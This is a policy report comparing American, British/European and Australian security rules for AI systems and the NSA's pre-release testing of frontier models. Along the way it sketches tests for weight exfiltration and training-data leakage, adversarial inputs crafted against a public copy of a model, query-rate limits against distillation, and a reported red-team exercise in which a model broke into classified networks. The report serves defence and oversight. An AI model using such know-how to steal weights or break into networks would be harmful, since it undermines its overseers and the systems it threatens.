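- To test for theft of the file, the assessor works from an account on the model's server and tries to send a dummy file of the same size to an outside address. After one fast attempt, the assessor tries again in small pieces over several weeks. The agency fails if the file gets out or nobody notices the attempt.
- To test for leaks through the model's answers, the assessor adds an invented applicant to the training data. After training, the assessor submits that application along with hundreds of near copies. If the original gets a noticeably different score, the model may have retained details of that record.

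The outline applies the control to deployment and maintenance but not to training, on the assumption that a leak during development may do less harm and that ordinary IT measures may prevent it. That assumption is reasonable for a model that ranks park rangers, but not for a leading AI laboratory with valuable unreleased models. Unlike RAND, the outline does not limit the number of copies or the speed of outgoing data. NIST could add such limits in its overlay for developers. In an earlier description of that work, NIST (2025) discussed mapping its controls to the model components in its guidance on secure AI development, "resources pending".

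### FedRAMP and the cloud

Many agencies will rent an AI service instead of running a model themselves. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration, lets a cloud provider go through one security assessment that many agencies can reuse. Its baselines come from SP 800-53. Each agency must still authorise its own use of the service, much as a military unit does after DISA approves a cloud service.

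Congress put FedRAMP into law in 2022, and in 2025 the programme began testing a faster process, FedRAMP 20x, that relies more on automated checks. Faster approval would help agencies keep up with new models. But most of FedRAMP's controls, like those in CNSSI 1253, cover the service around the model rather than the model's behaviour.

### M-25-21: governance and shared weights

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, is mainly about how federal agencies adopt AI and how it affects the public. It leaves general information security to other policies and excludes AI that is a component of a national security system.

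M-25-21 and NIST use the word "impact" differently. NIST's ratings measure the harm from a security failure. According to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*, AI is "high-impact" under M-25-21 if its output is a principal basis for certain decisions or actions, broadly those that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that decides who gets a benefit could therefore be high-impact under M-25-21 but only moderate-impact under NIST's ratings.

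According to OODA Loop's *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*, high-impact AI needs safeguards that include testing before deployment, independent review, human oversight and a way for the public to give feedback. An agency that can't properly reduce a system's risks must stop using it.

The Interior Department's ranking model may not be subject to these duties. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reported that the government's personnel office considers AI that supports applicant evaluation unlikely to fall into the category that needs more scrutiny. That would make sense if a manager reads the applications, but much less if the manager only interviews the applicants the model ranks highest.

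M-25-21, the rule that bears most directly on weights, requires agencies to share their custom-developed models, including the weights, with the rest of the government. Where practicable, they must also release AI code to the public as open-source software. An agency can refuse if sharing would break the law or a contract, or would create an identifiable risk to national security, privacy, public safety or its own systems. Agencies should also assess whether a model could reveal sensitive details of its training data, a point on which M-25-21 is more explicit than the order on classified information.

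Sharing a model that predicts when a snowplough will break down saves money, and the model would be of little interest to a spy. But the policy depends heavily on someone recognising the exceptions. If an agency shares a model trained on tax records and later discovers that it leaks those records, the agency can't be sure of retrieving every copy.

Agencies can also weaken their own AI rules. The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI directive in September 2026, in line with M-25-21's policy on sharing. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. A waiver must be consistent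 with law and government-wide policy, so the officer can't use one to override M-25-21. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubted that this limit would restrain an officer determined to justify a waiver.

A later memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds contract terms for language models. These terms concern accuracy and ideological neutrality, so they do little to protect against theft or sabotage. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

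### The two regimes point by point

| | Ordinary federal systems | National security systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | NIST writes standards, OMB sets policy and CISA issues directives to civilian agencies | The CNSS, with the National Manager for emergencies and cryptography |
| Legal force | NIST's baselines and M-25-21 bind agencies, but the AI overlays and profile will not by themselves | CNSS directives bind agencies, but the NSA's AI guidance doesn't by itself |
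| Assumed attacker | Varies by system; the overlay outline names none | "Sophisticated adversaries", in NSPM-12's words |
| Categorisation | The highest of three ratings sets one baseline | Three separate ratings select the controls |
| Encryption | Any suitable algorithm that NIST approves | The narrower set that the NSA approves |
| Personnel | Screening to suit the position | Clearance and need-to-know for classified data |
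| Supply chain | A preference for American AI, and contract terms to protect government data and avoid lock-in | No supplier may be able to disable or secretly change an AI system |
| Testing | Tests before deployment for high-impact AI; overlay tests unfinished | Assessment before authorisation; no public standard for AI behaviour |
| Publicity | Open drafts, public AI strategies and lists of AI uses | Some public standards, others on restricted networks |
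| Oversight | OMB and agencies' inspectors general | The CNSS and National Manager, with OMB for most civilian agencies |

Inspectors general, who are agencies' internal watchdogs, usually evaluate information security every year or hire an outside auditor to do so. For national security systems, the law lets the agency head choose the evaluator. This protects secrets, but it also gives the agency more influence over who checks its work.

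### Where civilian rules reach classified systems

A final NIST overlay might not automatically become part of the minimum requirements for classified AI, because NSPM-12 applies "all relevant standards issued by" NIST and NIST describes the overlays as guidelines. The CNSS could settle the matter by adopting the overlay or writing its own. If it waits for NIST's final texts, classified systems may have to do without them until 2027 or later.

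The governance rules for national security AI and ordinary federal AI are also supposed to become more alike. The AI policy that the CNSS and OMB must write under NSPM-11 could copy M-25-21's requirements to test systems before deployment, have them independently reviewed and stop using any that are too risky. The public list of AI uses would be harder to copy, because it could reveal what an intelligence agency is working on.

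Consistency wouldn't necessarily slow adoption. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption, but M-25-21 also directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. The two policies are quite similar on speed. The difference is that the civilian policy, M-25-21, has more detailed public safeguards, at least until the companion policy is published.

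An earlier presidential order directed FedRAMP to get cloud providers to recommend secure settings for their customers. The White House adapted this in NSPM-12, telling the CNSS to request similar recommendations by 10 October from providers that host national security systems. It exempted providers that support compartmented intelligence missions, and left the CIA and the CNSS to negotiate how to treat the CIA's commercial cloud.

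Some agencies also have trouble telling which regime applies. NSPM-12 orders a working group to clarify how civilian agencies identify national security systems and separate them from other systems. If an agency puts a system on the wrong list, it may apply the wrong encryption rules and send incident reports to the wrong office.

A model built under the ordinary rules can also end up in a national security system. Suppose the Interior Department publishes its model for predicting engine failures and the Air Force installs a copy on a Secret network. The Air Force can guard its copy well, but a foreign intelligence service can download the public one and test inputs on it until it finds sensor readings that hide a failing engine. The same readings would probably work against the classified copy. Retraining the model on Air Force data might help, but the Air Force would need to test whether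 those readings still worked.

### Whether the national security rules are stricter

The national security rules are clearly stricter in some respects. CNSA 2.0 requires 256-bit keys for AES, while NIST also allows 128-bit keys. Nobody can currently break either by trying every key, so the extra length mostly protects against better computers in the future. Clearances and compartments restrict access more than ordinary screening does, and the rule against kill switches goes well beyond M-25-21's advice to avoid dependence on one vendor.

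Civilian categorisation can be stricter than CNSSI 1253. For example, a flood-forecasting model at the National Weather Service may use only public data but must never fail during a storm. Its high availability rating alone would trigger the check on encrypted data, which CNSSI 1253 wouldn't require. The Weather Service could remove the check by tailoring the baseline, but would have to justify the change. CNSSI 1253 seems better here because it focuses effort where a failure would do harm.

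Civilian agencies also have firmer public duties to the people their AI affects. Unless the national security agencies have replaced the Biden-era framework without disclosing it, an analyst's AI assistant may have far better encryption than a benefits system but weaker rules on when officials must stop using it.

The public rules for both national security and ordinary federal AI systems contain little about protecting model weights. The CNSS baselines omit two controls that the NSA recommended in 2024: two-person approval and access decisions based on facts about the user and the data. NIST's January outline doesn't list them for its overlay either.

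Secrecy prevents a fuller comparison. The classified annex to NSPM-11, the testing methods and any unpublished CNSS standards could strictly limit the copying of weights or barely address it. Unpublished CNSS exceptions could also lower the minimum requirements. It is therefore unproven that national security rules are always stricter for AI, though they are for encryption and clearances.

Strict rules also achieve little if agencies can't carry them out. After NSPM-12, Hemant Baidwan, a former security chief at Homeland Security who now works for the company Knox, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems* that "many still have legacy systems" and incomplete inventories. His company may benefit if agencies buy help, but his complaint is plausible, and the order for a working group on inventories supports it. Incomplete inventories are a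 problem under either set of rules because an agency can't protect a copy of a model it doesn't know it has.

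## What the British and Australian signals agencies require

Britain and Australia also have signals agencies that spy on foreign communications and defend their own countries' systems. Britain's agency helped write a public AI security standard that any company can adopt. Australia's agency has added AI controls to a manual that covers government systems up to Top Secret, and it licenses private assessors to check many of those systems.

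### Britain's code and the European standard

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the defensive part of GCHQ, the British signals agency. The NCSC's slide set *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* describes the centre as the national technical authority on cyber security, but not a policy department or a regulator. The NCSC can advise a company to guard its model weights but can't fine it for refusing.

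The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) came from a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which worked closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, 80 percent of the 123 respondents to a consultation supported the plan for a code followed by an international standard. Most respondents were organisations, including industry associations. A voluntary code places little burden on the associations' members, so the result doesn't show that they would accept binding rules.

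ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and adopted the full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The deadline does not apply to AI companies. The Estonian body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation for the standard. DSIT (2025) promised to update the British code to match the European standard.

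The standard covers systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI, but it isn't meant for academics whose systems will never leave the laboratory. It gives most of the duties to developers, to the operators who deploy a system, and to "data custodians", who control the data it uses. One company can be all three. The 13 principles follow the life of a system:

| Stage | Principles | One of the requirements |
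|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Give the AI only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Publish hashes of model components that others will use |
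| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Tell users how the operator will use and store their data |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and fixes; 12. Monitor behaviour | Log what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Securely delete the data and settings of a retired model |

Under each principle, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The difference is important in the two principles most relevant to securing sensitive AI systems.

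**Principle 5, on assets,** has seven provisions, six of which are requirements. Developers, operators and data custodians must keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. They must also be able to track, authenticate and secure these assets and manage their versions. Operators must adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and should be able to restore a "known good state", such as a copy of the model from before someone poisoned it. Everyone involved, including users, must protect sensitive data such as training data. Those who design the model must check and clean its data and inputs, and do so again when they revise the model in response to user feedback.

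Only the last provision in the standard mentions weights by name. It requires developers to put "proportionate protections in place" if weights or training data could be confidential. A developer that keeps its weights behind a password and one that keeps them on an isolated network could both claim to comply. RAND's scale, by contrast, distinguishes the two by which attackers each would stop.

**Principle 9, on testing,** has six provisions, but only two are requirements. Developers must test everything they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must test a system before they deploy it. The other four are recommendations: using independent testers who know the technology, sharing the findings with operators, checking that nobody can work out confidential details of the model from its answers, and checking that users can't gain unintended influence over the system. A developer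 could therefore meet the standard without using independent testers or sharing its results.

A companion ETSI document, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate a system against the standard. But the standard doesn't name an assessor or set a penalty for failing. A customer can refuse to buy a system that fails, or write the standard into a contract and enforce the contract. An operator that chooses a poorly secured model must document its reasons, assess the risk, add other protections and share the documentation with users.

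The standard also does not distinguish between classified and unclassified systems, so any stricter British requirements for a Top Secret model have to come from elsewhere.

### Australia's manual

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) publishes the Information Security Manual, which it has recently updated about every three months. ASD's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026), part of the September edition, explains that organisations don't have to comply with the manual unless a law or a lawful direction compels them.

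The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) is the main source of binding requirements for Australian government agencies. The Department of Home Affairs issued the current release on 1 July 2026. According to the law firm Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*, which covers the 2025 release, the framework's requirements are mandatory for most federal departments and agencies. The department's secretary can also issue binding directions on advice from technical authorities, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. In February 2026, one such direction required agencies to find and update vulnerable Cisco networking systems. The secretary's power resembles the National Manager's emergency power in the United States, except that a civilian official holds it.

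Each control in the manual has a number and a list of the classifications it applies to. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026) and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) contain 22 controls in their sections on AI applications. They include:

- **ISM-2112:** AI applications that process classified data can't directly access public sources outside the system. A web search could disclose a secret that an analyst had typed into a prompt.
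- **ISM-2113:** A person must approve sensitive or high-impact actions before the AI carries them out.
- **ISM-2085:** The application doesn't reveal the model's exact confidence scores. Someone copying an image model learns more from "lorry, 71.3 percent" than from "lorry".
- **ISM-2086:** The organisation verifies the source and integrity of models and their weights.
- **ISM-2090:** The application limits the rate of queries, which slows distillation.
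- **ISM-2157:** A tool that an agent uses can do only what both the user and the agent have permission to do.

The last of these would have kept the Birch report from Ruth, because she had no right to read it even though the agent did. The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) shows that it was new that month, as were controls that give each agent its own identity and require a register of agents, their owners and their permissions. ASD and its partners, including the NSA, had recommended separate identities and a register in their April guidance, so ASD took about five months to turn that advice into numbered controls. By comparison, the CNSS's public baselines date from 2022.

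Two of the Australian controls are hard to satisfy together. ISM-2123 calls for secure deletion of all prompts and outputs when a chat is removed, while ISM-2159 calls for central logs of everything an agent produces, in enough detail to investigate an incident. If an insider uses an agent to collect secrets and then deletes the chat, investigators will need those logs. An agency should probably delete the user's copy and keep a protected one, but the wording of ISM-2123 doesn't clearly allow that.

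Of the 22 controls, 21 apply at every level from unclassified to Top Secret. A Top Secret assistant therefore gets almost the same AI-specific protection as an unclassified chatbot, and its extra security has to come from the manual's general controls. None of the 22 limits the number of copies of the weights or the speed of outgoing data. ASD suggests two-person approval for exceptionally consequential actions, but only in the explanatory text.

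### Licensed assessors

Who may assess a system depends on its classification and on who runs it:

| System | Who may assess it | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| An agency's own system, up to Secret | The agency's assessors or IRAP assessors | The agency's chief information security officer |
| Cloud services, outsourced services and gateways, up to Secret | IRAP assessors only | The same officer at the agency that uses the service |
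| Any Top Secret system | ASD's assessors or their delegates | ASD's Director-General or a delegate |

IRAP is the Infosec Registered Assessors Program. The Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP policy and procedures* (2020), last revised in June 2026, sets its entry requirements. Assessors must be Australian citizens with a security clearance, two professional qualifications and at least five years' experience. They must also take a course and score at least 80 percent in its exam.

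None of the recognised qualifications is specifically about AI. An assessor skilled in firewalls and logins may know little about testing for a poisoned model, though ASD can require further training.

Assessors find their own clients, so a company can choose who examines it and an assessor has a commercial reason not to be too harsh. To counter this, ASD requires assessors to declare any conflict of interest at least seven business days before they start. Working on a system, or advising on how to build it, counts as a conflict. Assessors also can't sign a confidentiality agreement that would keep their report from ASD. New assessors must send ASD every report, and ASD can remove assessors who repeatedly fall short of its standards.

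### After a bad report

An IRAP assessment has no pass mark and isn't a certification, according to the consultancy Cybernion's *IRAP Assessment FAQs* (2026). The assessment report gives the authorising officer evidence of a system's strengths and weaknesses, along with recommended fixes, and the officer decides what to do about them. GovTech Review's *Darktrace completes IRAP assessments for key products* wrongly reported that an assessment "authorises" two AI security products to handle data classified as Protected, the level below Secret.

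Suppose a department in Canberra wants to rent an AI assistant for Protected budget papers. The IRAP assessor finds that the assistant can search the web and that its agent opens files under its own broad account. The department's security officer could:

- refuse to authorise the assistant until the supplier fixes both faults;
- authorise it with web search and the agent switched off, perhaps only until the end of March;
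- accept the risk and authorise it as it is.

The officer can also revoke an authorisation if the risk becomes unacceptable. Another department could read the same report and decide differently, because its papers may be less sensitive.

Like the American rules, the manual doesn't specify whether replacing the model counts as a major change. ETSI is clearer, recommending, but not requiring, that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again.

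Agencies' own assessments are a weaker part of the Australian system. GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026) reported that 92 percent of agencies rated themselves effective overall under the PSPF in 2024–25, but 79 percent did so for technology security. Both figures may be too high. According to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*, the government planned a pilot to verify them because of the "optimism bias" common in self-assessment. The Pentagon has the same problem now that its contractors assess themselves.

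### What each approach gains and loses

| | European standard | Australian manual | American national security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | Most federal agencies, through the PSPF, and suppliers through contracts | Owners of national security systems must follow CNSS directives; the NSA's AI guidance is advisory |
| Who assesses | Developers and operators, ideally with independent testers | Agency staff, IRAP assessors or ASD | An assessor appointed by the agency's authorising official |
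| After a bad result | No penalty in the standard | Repairs, restrictions or refusal | Conditions or refusal |
| AI requirements | 13 principles | Numbered controls | No public baseline so far |
| Who can read them | Anyone | Anyone, including the Top Secret controls | Anyone for some, cleared staff for others |

The European standard has the widest reach. Even a company that has never worked for a government can adopt it, including for an unreleased commercial model that American national security rules would not cover. But it has to suit a small business with one chatbot as well as a leading laboratory, which is probably why it requires "proportionate" protection and leaves the details open. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to interpret "proportionate" loosely.

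Numbered controls are easier to check. An assessor can test ISM-2112 in a minute by asking the assistant to look something up on the web. Some numbered controls are still imprecise, though. ISM-1924 calls for applications to detect and mitigate hostile prompts but doesn't specify how many they must catch, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same filter complies.

Australia also concentrates a lot of power in its signals agency. ASD writes the manual, licenses the private assessors, and can both assess and authorise Top Secret systems across the government. This should make decisions more consistent, and ASD can use what it learns from one agency's AI system when it considers another's. But it can also assess and authorise its own Top Secret systems under rules it wrote. In the United States, an official in each agency normally authorises that agency's systems. This spreads the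 power but makes it more likely that one agency will accept a risk another would reject.

The American approach lets the government respond to a threat without revealing what it knows to the adversary. A classified rule could address a particular method of stealing weights that the NSA had learned about from intercepted messages, and publishing that rule would endanger the source. But suppliers without cleared staff can't design products to meet such a rule. Australia's practice suggests that much of a baseline can safely be public. A foreign spy learns almost nothing useful from a published rule that forbids a Top Secret AI assistant to search the web. However, ASD also issues separate communications security instructions that can take precedence over the manual, so a Top Secret system may have to meet more than the public controls.

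The CNSS could borrow many of the Australian controls fairly easily, since both countries base their authorisation process on the same NIST framework and the NSA already writes AI guidance with ASD. Neither the European standard nor the Australian AI controls provide detailed rules on protecting model weights, so the CNSS would have to find those elsewhere. The United States needs them more because American companies own most of the leading closed models.

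## The NSA's testing of frontier models before release

The rules described so far cover how well an AI system is protected. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the NSA the job of assessing what a new model could do to other people's systems. Neither assessment can replace the other, because a laboratory might protect a harmless model well and leave one that can break into banks on a poorly secured server.

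### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), after postponing a nearly identical order in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports the postponement. Section 3 of the signed order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that passes a certain threshold on these tests becomes a "covered frontier model".

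The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others, who only advise. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, judging individual models, or both. Defense One describes it as deciding which systems meet the threshold.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can:

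- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although some news reports describe them as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the NSA could start testing on 1 September. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed up to 90 days for this period, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

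Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the NSA finds. But the clause limits only section 3, so it doesn't affect the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls.

The order also imposes no security duties on the developer of a covered model, though a model unusually good at hacking is presumably an attractive target for theft.

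### What a secret benchmark can hide

The NSA has good reasons to keep its tests secret. Developers could train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and hackers might learn from the questions which techniques the NSA considers promising.

The threshold is also secret, which is harder to justify because a model's score depends heavily on how the testers run the test. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a practice network on each independent attempt. It will probably fail if the testers allow one attempt, but it has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once if they allow 20. The same model could fall on either side of a threshold depending on the number of attempts and the tools and time it gets for each. A real attacker can usually try many times, so a test that allows only one attempt would be too lenient.

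A developer that doesn't know these choices can't tell in advance whether its model will be covered. The framework lets the developer ask, but outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats similar models alike.

### Protecting the models that the government receives

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The framework should spell these out, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House hasn't published it.

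If the NSA tests a model on the developer's servers, the weights stay where they are, but the developer could see the classified test questions. If the NSA runs its own copy, the questions stay secret, but another copy of the weights has to be protected. Defense One notes that "access" could mean either arrangement.

The rules on how the NSA can use a model may matter most to developers. A company might be willing to let the agency measure its model's hacking ability but not use the model to look for flaws in foreign networks during those 30 days. The order leaves these rules to the framework.

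### Who takes part

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so observers had expected to see it. The official replied that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

On 4 August, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. This is the closest thing to a public list of participants, though a company that agreed may not have handed over a model.

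Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said, "We want access to all the models." He didn't name the companies involved or disclose whether any of them had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One cautioned that his remarks didn't show that the programme was fully running. The White House had told developers that it would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. The NSA can test those models after release, but nobody can recall them at that point.

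The government was already reviewing some models by other routes. In May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In June the White House pressed Meta to submit its models too (Hale, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, 2026). Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave them early access to a cybersecurity model that month. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror these evaluations.

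Attempts to learn more have had limited success. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By mid-September it had received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

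### Mythos and the classified systems

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, Gen. Joshua Rudd, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. This is the best-known claim about what a frontier model can do to government networks. Anthropic had withheld the first version of Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws.

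The Economist cited the remark. Its defence editor then wrote that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was part of a red-team exercise on internal networks (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). The NSA's red teams had used Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for security researchers and other selected organisations.

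Warner's account is second-hand, and a journalist attributed the correction to an unnamed official. If the official is right, the claim is much less alarming than it sounded, because red-teamers have permission to attack and often start with advantages such as a staff login or a map of the network. An outsider would first have to reach the classified network, which is usually cut off from the internet.

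The exercise may still have found something serious. A model that can turn an ordinary login into control of a classified network within hours would be very useful to a disloyal employee. It is impossible to say how much of the result was due to the model and how much to weak networks without knowing where the red team started, which systems it attacked and what it reached. The official's correction also did little to settle how dangerous such models are in general. The same month, the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that such models could sharply change cyber threats within months.

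### The encryption findings of December 2026

The episode began in July, when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES that scrambles data fewer times than the real cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

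The talks that led to the reported request to pause AI research on code-breaking had been going on privately since the summer, according to VandeHei. The laboratories hadn't cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Reuters went further in a report that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November.

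On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

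The statement did not mention a pause, but the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests that they had some reason to make this argument. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the government issued its own reassurance the same day.

On 6 December, VandeHei claimed more broadly in Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The Reuters report, published the same day, described rules the NSA was considering. Besides the clearances and first look at findings, the rules included limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters couldn't determine whether the rules would be formal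 requirements or which agency would enforce them.

*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in the 8 December statement quoted by Lotz, the NSA denied slowing technology but did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial and the reported request could both be accurate, since an agency might ask three companies to stop one kind of research and still believe that AI as a whole is advancing at full speed.

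The companies' findings and their reports to the government are therefore on the record, but the pause is not. The pause is still fairly likely to have happened, because The Information, The New York Times, Reuters and Axios all reported pauses, though they may have shared sources. The evidence that the NSA slows unreleased models is weaker, since only VandeHei's article reports it. If either claim is accurate, the NSA is using influence that the June order doesn't give it.

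### The case for the NSA as tester

The NSA's supporters point mainly to its expertise. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models and handle an encryption crisis. That claim is probably too strong for testing in general, because NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also evaluates models. It is much more plausible for code-breaking, since a civilian body would struggle to judge how close a model was to breaking a cipher.

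The NSA also knows things about attackers that a civilian tester doesn't. If intercepted messages showed that a hostile service had plenty of stolen passwords but few people who understood power-station software, a model that was good with such software would deserve special attention, even if its overall score was ordinary. A public benchmark couldn't reflect this intelligence without revealing its source.

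Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models that could be used for hacking and defence. He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions on code-breaking research.

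The December episode partly supports this case. The companies took a dangerous discovery to the government, and the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. A voluntary channel can evidently carry sensitive information quickly, but the episode doesn't show whether it could stop a determined developer from releasing a dangerous model.

### The case against

Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Secrecy and voluntary participation are each defensible, but they work badly together because the public can't tell which companies have declined to take part, and the government can't use the order to compel them.

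Secrecy also favours large companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it to publish the framework. A small laboratory that missed the August meeting may not know the terms when it decides whether to join.

There is no public appeal procedure. Section 5(c) of the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer that disagrees with the NSA can withdraw, which gives it some protection, but perhaps less than it appears. Other developers asked to cooperate voluntarily will remember that in June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to pull back Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The administration then worked with Anthropic on security before allowing the models' release.

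The NSA's spying mission creates a further conflict. The agency has used Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to apply Mythos to intelligence, though whether this included offensive missions was unconfirmed. The agency that decides whether a model is dangerous may therefore also want to use it as a weapon, and a month of early access would give it a head start.

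Early access could also help the NSA find more software flaws to exploit or have fixed. Another part of the order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with help from the NSA and CISA, to find flaws and distribute fixes. That part doesn't require the NSA to share every flaw it finds.

The NSA behaved better in December than this argument would predict. As a code-breaking agency, it had an obvious interest in keeping the weaknesses quiet, but it urged everyone to adopt stronger encryption, which will make its own spying harder. The proposed first look at new findings would still let it decide each time whether to keep a weakness quiet, without outsiders knowing.

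Restrictions could also fail because they bind only American companies. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A Reuters source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead if Chinese laboratories had kept working. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that both industry and independent experts thought such controls would harm national security. A short pause to repair systems is easier to defend than a permanent restriction, because the extra time helps defenders only if they use it to replace the weak encryption.

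The government could answer several of these objections without publishing the tests. It could disclose how many models the NSA has examined, how many were covered and how often officials asked for a delay. It could also let developers appeal to someone outside the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally for relying on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions.

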